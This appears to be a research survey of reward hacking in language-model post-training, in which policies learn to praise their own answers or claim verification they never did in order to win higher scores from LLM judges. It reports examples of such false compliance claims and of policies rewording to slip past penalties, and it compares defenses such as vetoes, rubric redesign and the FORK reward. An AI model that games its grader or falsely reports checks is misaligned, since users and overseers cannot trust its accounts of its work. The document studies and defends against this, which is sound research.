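Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favor. It can add one penalty at a time, and only for a pattern it finds in responses to at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list of penalties. The method drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses shows that pattern anymore.

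Over 200 steps, the policies trained with penalties did better on outside benchmarks, both at their best and at the end:

| Task | Reward | Best score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties also helped when used with the retrained reward model, so the two defenses can work together. By the end of the counseling run without penalties, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 patterns, and the average was more than four per reply. With penalties, the average was below two.

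Dynalize can only react to a pattern that has already appeared. One habitual opening word spread just as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty for that word took effect. The frequency of updates therefore matters. If a claim starts in 1% of responses and doubles every ten steps, it reaches 64% after 60 steps. Updating every five steps can catch it early, but retraining a judge every hundred steps will be too late.

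The model that proposes the penalties could also miss self-advocacy. An opening word used in most replies is easy to detect, but the model receives only the responses and their scores, so it may classify a claim to have checked the work as good practice. As with any penalty, the policy could switch to wording that the checking model misses.

### Training the judge and the policy together

A developer can keep updating the judge's weights during training instead of adding penalties. This requires a steady supply of correct labels for the policy's latest responses. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model in the same run and relies on a rule-based checker for these labels. Such checkers reject some correct answers but rarely accept a wrong one, so the answers they accept are reliable examples of correct work. The paper reports less reward hacking and better overall results than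 with a fixed reward model, but the approach works only where such a checker exists.

Without one, the labels may come from language models, as they did for DeepSeek's proof judge. Each update can then strengthen a blind spot those models share. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns of this outcome for joint training in general, where the policy and the judge may adapt to each other without either being right, which would be a new, less visible form of reward hacking.

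Another source of labels is text that the policy didn't write. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), a discriminator model learns to distinguish the policy's current music from music in a dataset, and the policy earns extra reward for music that the discriminator classifies as coming from the dataset. As soon as the policy adopts an easy trick, the discriminator can use the trick to recognize the policy's output, and it starts to penalize the trick.

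A discriminator trained on experts' written answers would probably penalize self-praise, because experts seldom write it. It would also penalize any other difference between the policy's answers and the experts', including better explanations.

Joint training can be unstable. If the discriminator improves too quickly, it recognizes everything the policy produces and gives every output about the same low score, which leaves the policy with nothing to learn from. The music researchers therefore pause the discriminator's training whenever the policy falls too far behind. With GRPO, the same version of the judge also has to score all the responses in a group. An update that lowers every score by 0.1 doesn't change the advantages if it applies to the whole group, but if it comes halfway through, the responses scored before it appear better than they are.

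A judge that learns only from the latest exploits may also forget how to recognize old ones, and the policy can then return to them. Bukharin and colleagues avoid this by keeping all earlier adversarial pairs and training each new reward model from scratch. Dynalize drops a penalty once the penalized pattern disappears, so it would have to rediscover the pattern if the policy returned to it.

Regular updates can make a judge better at looking past appearances. *VERA* (2026) adapts its judge periodically and tests it on LLMBar, where the judge has to choose between a response that follows the instruction and one with misleading surface features. On the adversarial part of this benchmark, the updated judges were right more often than those trained by the stronger of the baseline methods:

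| Judge size | Baseline | Periodically updated |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 59.6% | 65.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | 57.1% | 70.2% |

The better judge still picks the wrong response in three out of ten pairs, compared with five out of ten for guessing. The gains were much smaller on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the objectively correct answer in a pair, and the 14B judge reached only 62.1%. Both tests use fixed responses. The results suggest that the judges learned to resist misleading presentation more than they learned to recognize correct answers, which might help against bare assurances but less against a plausible false report of a check.

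A developer can also leave the judge as it is and train an opponent for the policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model learns to play both sides of a debate before a frozen, weaker judge that solves only about 66% of the problems by itself. The paper counts a run as reward hacking if the judge's verdicts become less accurate during training, and reports that debate reduces this. When one side finds a new way to mislead the judge, the other can earn reward by exposing it, so the defense adapts without any change to the judge. If a response gives 74 and claims "I went through the days again on a calendar", an opponent could count the days to show that 74 is wrong. If the response gives the correct answer, 75, the opponent can only object that it contains no second count, and the judge still has to decide whether that matters.

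## Do rubric items that penalize self-praise stop it?

A developer can also add a rubric item that lowers a response's score for self-praise. This goes further than Wang and colleagues did in their regrading prompt, where they only told the judge to give claims no credit.

Rubrics often lack an item penalizing self-praise at first. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) observes that initial rubrics mostly describe what an ideal response should contain and put less emphasis on what it should avoid. Researchers at Meta and Ant Group added items against self-praise only after their policies had begun to exploit the judge.

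### Five points against twenty

Suppose a rubric has 100 points and gives 5 of them to any response without self-praise. A response earns 60 points for its substance. If it also praises itself, the judge credits it with another 20 points on other items. The table compares the 5-point item with a veto, which sets the whole score to zero when the judge finds self-praise:

| Response | 5-point item | The same item as a veto |
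|---|---|---|
| No self-praise | 65 | 65 |
| Self-praise that the item catches | 80 | 0 |
| Self-praise that the item misses | 85 | 85 |

Even if the 5-point item catches self-praise every time, a response still gains 15 points by praising itself. Under GRPO, the item may make no difference, because the size of the gain cancels out when the responses in a group are otherwise equal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general problem with weighted sums, which let a response make up for failing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones.

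Giving the item more weight can fix this, but the developer has to know how much weight is enough. If self-praise gains 20 points, the item must subtract more than 20 points divided by the share of self-praise it catches. If it catches 80%, it must subtract more than 25 points. A weight chosen for a gain of 20 points will be too low on questions where self-praise gains 40.

The veto doesn't require such a calculation, and it works even if it misses most self-praise. If it catches only 30%, a self-praising response scores 59.5 on average, compared with 65 without the praise. Self-praise lowers the average score as long as the veto catches more than about 24% of it.

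The veto is less effective on hard questions, where the policy has few points to lose. If the substance earns only 10 points, a response scores 15 without self-praise and 35 with undetected self-praise. The veto must then catch more than 57% of self-praising responses for self-praise to lower the expected score.

A veto also erases differences in quality. If it catches self-praise in all eight responses in a group, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If only one response is free of self-praise, it gets the full advantage of 2.65 even if it's the worst answer of the eight. A developer who adds a veto after self-praise has spread may therefore see little improvement in the answers until self-praise becomes less common.

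A score of zero can even be a reward, because some rubrics allow negative scores. A response that would have scored −20 could then raise its score to zero by praising itself. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), which concerns image generators, avoids this with a one-sided veto:

new reward = *z* − *v* × max(*z*, 0),

where *z* is the original reward and *v* is 1 if the judge detects a known exploit and 0 otherwise. The veto cancels a positive reward and leaves a negative one as it was. It also pays nothing for avoiding the exploit, since such a payment could become a new target for the policy. The 5-point item does pay for this, so even an empty response would earn 5 points.

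### RIFL: every item is a veto

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a method called RIFL to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. The judge, a fine-tuned copy of the same model, answers yes or no to each item in the rubric. The response gets a reward of 1 if it passes every item and 0 if it fails any.

In early experiments by He et al., the policy began to mislead the judge by stating in its responses that it had followed all the instructions. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric: the response must be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation," and it must be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. They report that these additions fully solved the problem in their experiments.

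Their evidence for this is qualitative. They also trained a policy without the two items and found that it tended to write responses that were too long or contained artifacts. In their example, a teacher asks for jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the items gives five jokes and stops. The policy trained without the items follows most of its jokes with an explanation of how they meet the requirements, says that the whole set meets them, and then repeats the set several times. This is a continued-training test, but He and colleagues don't report how often either policy praised itself.

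Some of the improvement may come from the fine-tuned judge. Fine-tuning raised its agreement with human graders from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, and He and colleagues say it also helped against the misleading statements. In another of their examples, a policy trained with the original judge finishes a party invitation, counts its own exclamation points, and repeatedly rewrites the invitation. They don't say whether that run included the two rubric items. If it did, the original judge failed to enforce them.

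He and colleagues also compared the all-or-nothing reward with one based on the fraction of items passed. The policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1 on their benchmark, and the one trained with the fractional reward scored 53.6. The benchmark favors the all-or-nothing policy because its scoring also counts a response only if every criterion is met. The fractional policy did better, 64.4 to 56.4, on the part of the benchmark that tests instructions from earlier in a conversation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the reward whenever a response contains self-praise, because it changed how every item counts.

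The all-or-nothing reward has the same weakness on hard questions as other vetoes, but in a more extreme form. If the policy can't meet one of the requirements, an honest response gets no reward. A self-praising response gets the full reward whenever the judge wrongly marks that requirement as met and misses the self-praise, so self-praise can't lower the policy's reward and might raise it.

### Rubric Anchors: a separate check for two habits

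*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a veto separate from the ordinary rubric. The researchers were training Qwen3-30B-A3B, mainly on writing and emotional conversation, and in the first stages the policy quickly learned to exploit particular rubric items. They collected responses with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring patterns, and wrote the veto rubric against two of them, praise for the user's question and praise for the response itself. They used this rubric in all later stages of training.

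The rubric takes the form of step-by-step instructions for a language model. The model first checks whether the opening sentence compliments the question. It then looks for three forms of self-praise:

- a sentence that names the response and calls it good
- a note that praises the response's completeness, structure or sources
- a bold label followed by praise of the response

The model quotes any passage that shows either of the two habits and returns true or false for each habit. If either is present, the response gets no score, whatever its other merits.

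In the date question, the check would probably catch "This answer is correct and complete." It would not penalize caveats such as the note that the number is 76 if the user wants both end dates counted, because they contain no praise. But it would probably also miss claims of verification such as "I went through the days again on a calendar," which contain no praise either.

According to Huang and colleagues, the defense made training more stable, allowed longer runs, and reduced the sudden jumps in reward that had made earlier runs useless. They give no figures and describe no comparison run without the defense. The later stages were more complex than the early ones, so other changes may have contributed. The finished policy scored an average of 5.2 points higher than the original model on seven benchmarks, but that gain reflects the whole training method.

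### Kimi K2: rules that the judge may outweigh

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes weaker rules. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model judges its own responses by comparing them in pairs against several sets of rubrics. The resulting ranking determines the reward.

Moonshot AI wrote one of these sets to eliminate reward hacking. Its two rules say that a response must not open with a compliment to the user or the question, and must not explain why it is good or how it fulfilled the request. A response may still describe its content.

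Developers can designate some rubrics as mandatory, but the judge may still weigh them against its "internal priors". A response that breaks one of these rules therefore doesn't automatically lose the comparison or a fixed number of points. The report doesn't describe what behavior prompted the rules or measure their effect.

For tasks with complex instructions, Moonshot AI added a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed them. Unlike the general rule against explaining success, such a check could leave true claims unpenalized. But to distinguish true claims from false ones, it has to establish whether the response followed the instructions.

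### Counting self-praise

None of the three systems comes with a count of self-praise before and after the defense, though such a count isn't hard to make. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives one for policies trained with different rubric rewards, using 541 responses by each policy to IFEval:

| Reward used in training | Responses ending in a summary or self-assessment | Explicit claims of compliance |
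|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10 | 1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 |
| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 |
| ReVeR, the paper's own method | 15–23 | at most 2 |

The counts for Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM come from policies trained with GRPO. The Rubric-ARM policy also failed 63% of the capitalization instructions. Its accuracy rose by 12 points when the test also accepted responses that passed once their first line, last line or markdown emphasis was removed, so the text it added around its answers was breaking instructions that the answers followed. The Rubric-RM policy rarely claimed compliance but still failed 34% of the capitalization instructions, so a low count of claims doesn't mean that a policy follows instructions well.

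The same count could test an item against self-praise, in a pair of runs with and without the item.

### A measured comparison of vetoes and averages

*CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) measured the difference between a veto and a weighted average in continued training, though for exploits other than self-praise. The method compares the policy's highest-scoring response to each prompt with a reference response by GPT-4.1. If the judge decides that the policy's response exploits the rubric, it rewrites the exploited item or adds one that forbids the exploit. One such item requires the response to stay in the prompt's language.

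They trained Qwen2.5-7B for about 300 steps with several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Arena-Hard-2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| With two general items against exploits | 2.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| With new items, averaged with the rest | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| With new items as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| With new items as vetoes, but no reference response | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

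The vetoes did better than averaging on all three benchmarks. Li and colleagues explain that averaging lets a policy violate one of the new items and make up the lost points elsewhere, as in the example with 5 and 20 points. But the differences are fairly small, and the two general items did slightly better than the vetoes on FollowBench.

The last row of the table shows that a veto can hurt performance when it enforces bad items. Without a reference response, the judge often misidentified exploits, and people agreed with 67% of its decisions, compared with 99% when it had the reference. On both InfoBench and FollowBench, the policy trained on those vetoes did worse than one trained on the ordinary rubric. Li and colleagues point out that a veto amplifies a mistaken item as much as a correct one.

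### What the items do to honest statements

False alarms discourage honest caveats, as they do with a penalty on claims that a filter detects, and a veto makes the loss from each false alarm much larger. In the example with 100 points, a response loses 5 points to a false alarm under the small item and all 65 under the veto. If the judge mistakes a caveat for self-praise one time in ten, including the caveat lowers the score by an average of 0.5 points under the item and 6.5 under the veto.

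Rubric items that penalize self-praise can also penalize honest reports of checks. Huang and colleagues give a note saying that the response follows the latest guidelines as an example of self-praise. A medical answer could therefore lose its whole score for truthfully saying which guidelines it follows. RIFL adds its item to every prompt, presumably including any that ask the model to evaluate its own work. A policy that followed such an instruction at length could fail the item for doing so.

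The rule in *Kimi K2* against explaining how a response fulfilled the request could penalize useful summaries. Someone who asks for changes to a long document may want to know which ones the model made. The exception for describing content could cover such a summary, but the judge has to distinguish description from justification.

Moonshot AI acknowledges that its rubrics may favor confident responses even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. It says the rules prohibit disclaimers and hedging as well as self-assessments, and often penalize such phrases even though they can express real uncertainty. As a result, the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. Neither of the two published rules mentions hedging, so the judge may be applying them more broadly than they are written.

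The rules are only part of the explanation for overconfidence. Under another Moonshot AI rubric, a response should give a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice, which also discourages a policy from presenting several possibilities. The report describes overconfidence as a possible side effect but doesn't measure it.

The Rubric Anchors check flags only statements that praise or affirm the response. A rubric item worded this way should not penalize admissions of doubt, at least if the judge follows the wording. A developer can test this by asking questions with a known ambiguity or missing information and counting how many responses mention it before and after training with the item.

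### Does the policy find new wording?

Like a penalty on detected claims, a veto rewards wording that escapes detection. In the example, switching to such wording gains 85 points under the veto, compared with 5 under the small item. Existing defenses already leave gaps. RIFL's item objects to "very verbose" self-evaluation, so a single short sentence may pass, and the Rubric Anchors check has no pattern for a response that claims to have verified its work without praising it.

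No report from 2026 appears to document a policy that changed its phrasing after a developer added an item against self-praise. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other exploits. In the *CARE* experiments, the win rate of a policy trained with the ordinary rubric peaked against GPT-4.1's responses around step 100. A policy trained with two general items against exploits improved for longer, but its win rate also started to fall after about step 220. Li and colleagues attribute this later decline to new exploits that the fixed items didn't cover. The win rate alone can't confirm this, because it doesn't show what changed in the responses.

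Baldo and colleagues tracked each penalized pattern in their counseling run. Some rare patterns disappeared within a few steps of being penalized. The most common ones became much less frequent but persisted at low rates until the end of training, even though the deduction of 0.5 per pattern was large compared with the reward model's average score of about 0.9 late in the run. A penalty can therefore make a pattern rare without eliminating it, and if the developer then removes the penalty, training can amplify the remaining cases again.

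## Which rubric structures leave less to gain from claims?

A rubric item against self-praise lowers the score of responses that contain it, but a claim can still earn credit on the other items. Developers can reduce that credit by rewording those items or changing how the item scores are combined. Experiments with such changes mostly measure rubric gaming in general, meaning any rise in the rubric score without a better answer. They rarely count self-assessments or claimed checks, so most of their results are only indirect evidence about self-advocacy.

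### One criterion in three forms

The rubric for the date question gave 0.3 of its 2.0 points to a response that "verifies the result by a second method". This wording doesn't tell the judge what to look for. A developer could replace it with any of these:

- **Mention:** The response mentions that a second method confirmed the result.
- **Demonstrated content:** The response writes out a second calculation with its intermediate numbers.
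- **Checked result:** The response writes out a second calculation, every step of it is correct, and it gives 75.

The table shows the total score from a judge that applies each version exactly as written. Every response starts with the correct first count, which earns 1.7 points.

| What follows the first count | Mention | Demonstrated content | Checked result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
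| "I went through the days again on a calendar and got the same number. This answer is correct and complete." | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "Counting by month, 29 days remain in March, April has 30 and 17 fall in May, again 75." | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| The same sentence with the correct 28 days for March | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the mention version, the self-advocating response gains 0.15 even though the judge makes no mistake, because the item requires a mention and the response contains one. A more capable judge would give the same score.

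The demonstrated-content version requires the judge to look for a calculation, so the calendar remark doesn't satisfy it. Like an instruction to quote evidence, it directs the judge to particular text, but a policy can still satisfy it with an incorrect calculation (the correct sum of 29 + 30 + 17 is 76). Only the checked-result version requires the judge to do the addition, so it needs a judge that can do the check, and it takes more compute.

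A rubric item worded only as "the answer is correct" is weaker than the checked-result version because it doesn't specify the steps to check. On a hard question, the judge may then rely on how sure the response sounds.

### How much rubric weight goes to presence

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Presence-based items, which reward a response for containing something, had 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based items, which require a response to be free of errors or other faults, had 8.6%. The table also shows how often responses satisfied each kind of item before and after training with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B:

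| What the item requires | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Respect for a constraint | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correctness that the judge must verify | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

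The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can satisfy with one stock sentence. The imbalance is smaller in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, which place 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence.

The 90.2% overstates how much of a rubric's weight a bare claim such as "This answer is complete" can earn. Almost half of the weight is on items that require specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The developer has already written the correct fact into these items, so the judge only has to check whether the response states it, and a bare claim doesn't.

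Absence-based items may be more exposed to claims than their small weight suggests. To confirm that a response contains no errors, the judge has to check every statement. If the response also says that it contains no errors, only that sentence directly addresses the item. One prompt in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by letting the judge raise the weight of absence-based items while requiring that the response's own statements about what it avoids not influence the new weight. None of these studies measured how often such statements earn credit.

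### Testing the rubric with edited answers

A developer can find out what a rubric rewards without training a policy. The researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took an untrained model's answers to 300 prompts in each of four domains and edited them. One edit named something from the rubric without analyzing it. Another added correct, relevant material that no item required. They then recorded how much each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 100 points:

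| Domain | Naming an item | Adding unrequested material | Naming edits with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 37 of 300 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 66 of 300 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 71 of 300 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | 195 of 300 |

In medicine, naming an item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by about one point, so the gain from naming is more than noise. In science, naming an item did not raise the reward. The science items often require a derivation, such as working out a threshold energy from a conserved quantity, and a response can't satisfy them just by using the right term.

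This fits the distinction between mentioning content and demonstrating it, but doesn't isolate the effect of that distinction, because the tasks and the number of rubric items also differed. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 items per question, while the others had 27 to 32.

None of these edits added a claim about the answer. A developer could test one by appending "I checked this against current guidelines" to a few hundred answers and rescoring them. Because the test uses fixed answers, it would show only which rubric items a claim can earn credit for at the start of training.

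### When the judge follows the rubric and the answers get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues separate errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. In their comparison described earlier, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many judging errors as GPT-OSS-120B. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medicine, the share of new credits that the reference panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

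They also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an item with several requirements when the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, it credited something the response implied or left unexplained. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The classification has no category for self-assessments, so the study can't show how many of these errors followed from a claim.

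To look for gaps in the rubric, the paper compares the final medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained model. The reference panel judged pairs of responses with and without the rubric. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The paper also gives counts for the 432 of 500 prompts where neither comparison was a tie, from which the corresponding figures are 86.3% and 82.2%. The rubric reversed the panel's preference on 304 of those 432 prompts, or 70%.

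When the panel rated responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric, training had improved only completeness:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As they satisfied more presence-based items, they contained more false statements, but the share of statements that were false did not rise with the number of items satisfied. Because the rating scale counted errors, the lower rating for factual correctness may come largely from the responses' length.

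A stronger training judge reduced the damage. When GPT-5.4 alone rated the policies from all four runs without the rubric, the overall loss in medicine was 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31. The science policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B still won only 37.6% of these comparisons with the untrained model.

The panel's preference without a rubric also depends on its instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told it to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This rule is sensible, but it favors the untrained model. Ryu and colleagues found that one of their policies beat the untrained model in 20.7% of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt and in 88.6% under another. They did not try the second prompt on policies trained with an ordinary rubric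 reward.

*Scoring Higher* also had two other judges compare responses without a rubric. In medicine, both also preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of decided pairs. In science they disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model in 1.2% of decided pairs and the other in 90.3%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. The reversal is therefore well supported for medical advice, but it isn't a general property of rubric training.

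### Joint criteria with failure clauses

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which limits how far easy items can make up for a missing essential one. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 items of a medical rubric into two to five groups, called dimensions, and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. A dimension earns its weight only if the response meets all of its requirements:

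reward = (total weight of satisfied dimensions) ÷ (total weight of all dimensions).

Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which describes a flaw, such as advice that delays urgent care, that makes the response fail that dimension regardless of what else it contains. The judge gives one verdict per dimension.

Joint criteria can reduce or increase the gain from a false claim, depending on how good the rest of the response is. Suppose a dimension combines *n* items of equal weight, and the response meets each of the others with probability *p*, independently. If a claim persuades the judge that one more item is met, then

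gain with joint criteria ÷ gain with a weighted sum = *n* × *p*ⁿ⁻¹.

With four items and *p* = 0.3, joint criteria cut the gain from a claim to about a tenth. With *p* = 0.9, they almost triple it, because the claim is then likely to complete the dimension and add the dimension's full weight to the score. At *p* ≈ 0.63, the gain is the same with or without joint criteria.

The date question is an extreme case. If its three items form one dimension, the first count alone scores 0 because it lacks a second method, and a judge that wrongly accepts the calendar remark raises the score to 1.00. With the weighted sum, the same mistake raises the score only from 0.85 to 1.00. Joint criteria therefore help most against claims attached to poor answers. For good answers, they need a failure clause that covers the claim, such as "fails if the response reports a check without showing it".

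The judge must also enforce the joint requirement. In the classification by Mahmoud and colleagues, the most common kind of error was accepting items that a response only partly meets.

The experiments tested medical advice rather than self-advocacy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, with eight responses per prompt, and repeated each run with three random seeds. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave the policies two HealthBench scores. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly.

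| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall rating based on all items | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the rubric items without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of those points, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. The failure clauses account for about 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Shorter responses alone recovered almost nothing.

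Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the worse answers to what the rubrics left out, while *Scoring Higher* attributes them to the weighted sum. The table partly supports both explanations. Changing only how the items are combined helped, but most of the loss remained. Adding one general item, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness to 34.2 with the weighted sum and 43.1 with ProRubric. That item closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so some improvement is unsurprising.

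One overall rating did as well as ProRubric without any rewriting, but a claim of completeness could influence the whole score. When a judge checks separate items, such a claim may win only the items it seems to address. The experiment doesn't show whether claims influenced the overall rating.

In the edit test, naming an item in a medical answer raised the score by 7.3 points under the weighted sum and by 2.2 under ProRubric, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the score under the weighted sum but lowered it by 5.8 points under ProRubric. A policy can still raise its ProRubric score by adding material that completes another dimension. Responses from the policy trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, and every policy in the table gave less appropriate responses than that model.

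### A reward that counts unneeded sentences

In an ordinary rubric, a sentence that satisfies no item does not lower the score, so a policy can add claims in case one of them persuades the judge. Ryu and colleagues penalize such sentences with a reward called FORK. It combines coverage, the usual weighted share of satisfied items, with precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

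To decide which sentences are necessary, the judge first matches each satisfied item with the sentences that satisfy it. Every item has one unit of credit, which those sentences share equally. If three sentences repeat the same point, each gets a third. The judge then sets a threshold for the response, and sentences below it count as unnecessary. Separately, the judge decides whether each sentence is correct. The reward is

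reward = (1 + *β*²) × precision × coverage ÷ (*β*² × precision + coverage),

where *β* sets the importance of coverage relative to precision. With *β* = 1, this is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low.

For the date question, the formula gives the following rewards if every sentence counts toward precision:

| Response | Weighted sum | FORK (*β* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First count only | 0.85 | 0.92 |
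| With the calendar remark and "This answer is correct and complete", neither credited | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| The same response, with the calendar remark credited as a correct second method | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| With the calendar remark only, credited as a correct second method | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With only the note that the number is 76 if both end dates count | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The empty self-assessment now lowers the score, even when the judge wrongly credits the calendar remark next to it. A policy scores higher if it drops the self-assessment and keeps the remark. FORK therefore discourages claims that satisfy no item but still rewards a claimed check that the judge accepts.

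The last row shows a serious side effect. The note about the end dates is useful, but it counts as unnecessary and lowers the reward because the rubric has no item for it. The rubric determines what FORK counts as necessary, so a developer who wants honest caveats has to include items for them.

It also matters how a program handles sentences with nothing to fact-check. The prompt for judging correctness gives them a separate label, which also covers comments on the answer itself. If a developer left sentences with that label out of the precision count, an answer could again include "This answer is correct and complete" without penalty.

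In a long response, one extra sentence that earns no credit lowers the reward only slightly. Suppose coverage is 0.35 and 20 of 40 sentences count toward precision. Adding an uncredited claim lowers the reward from 0.412 to 0.408. If the claim leads the judge to raise coverage by even 0.007, the reward ends up higher than it would be without the claim. However, in a GRPO group of otherwise equal responses, even the small loss gives the response with the uncredited claim a strongly negative advantage.

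Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same kind of medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge. GPT-5.4 then evaluated the policies:

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Ordinary rubric plus two general items | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
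| More weight on absence-based items | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New items added at every step | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference of the judge | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (*β* = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

According to the paper's abstract, FORK reached 68.0%, while the best rubric-based alternative reached 10.6%. The ordinary rubric reached 3.1%. On HealthBench, FORK's policy won 74.1% of comparisons and the ordinary policy won 7.1%. The gap was smaller in science, with *β* = 1.25, at 61.5% to 38.6%.

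The two general items required that every part of the response be needed and every claim be correct. They didn't work, probably because many other items rewarded more content and because each gave only a single yes-or-no verdict. Once a response contains one error, it fails the correctness item, and further errors carry no added penalty. FORK lowers the score a little for each bad sentence, so removing any one of them raises the score.

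FORK's lead over the overall-preference reward is much smaller. For that reward, the judge chose the better of two responses, considering coverage, correctness and necessity together. The resulting policy was preferred almost as often as FORK's but covered less of the rubric. Much of the improvement may therefore come from telling the judge to consider necessity and correctness at all, and FORK's counting may mainly preserve coverage.

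The paper has one example directly about claimed checks. On a science question about the work done by a force along a circle, the policy trained on the ordinary rubric correctly calculated 2π, then added a verification step that wrongly treated the force as conservative, which would make the work zero. The response explained away the contradiction and repeated 2π. GPT-5.4 marked the entire verification step as unnecessary, and the response from FORK's policy had no such step. Ryu and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration and report no count of false checks, so the example shows that the ordinary reward can produce a false check, but not how often it does.

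### Leaving out or revising items

A policy can learn to exploit a rubric item because the item is always there. *Rubric Dropout*, a method by Yang and colleagues that *Scoring Higher* cites, omits items at random during training. If the judge omits an item for a whole GRPO group half the time, a claim that can gain credit only on that item gives a response an advantage in half as many groups. When only one response in each group makes the claim and the responses are otherwise equal, that response's average advantage falls from 2.65 to about 1.32.

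That is a modest reduction, and it would be even smaller for a general claim. If "all requirements are met" persuades the judge on five items, at least one of the five remains in 97% of groups. Random omission should therefore work better against text written for one item than against broad self-assessments.

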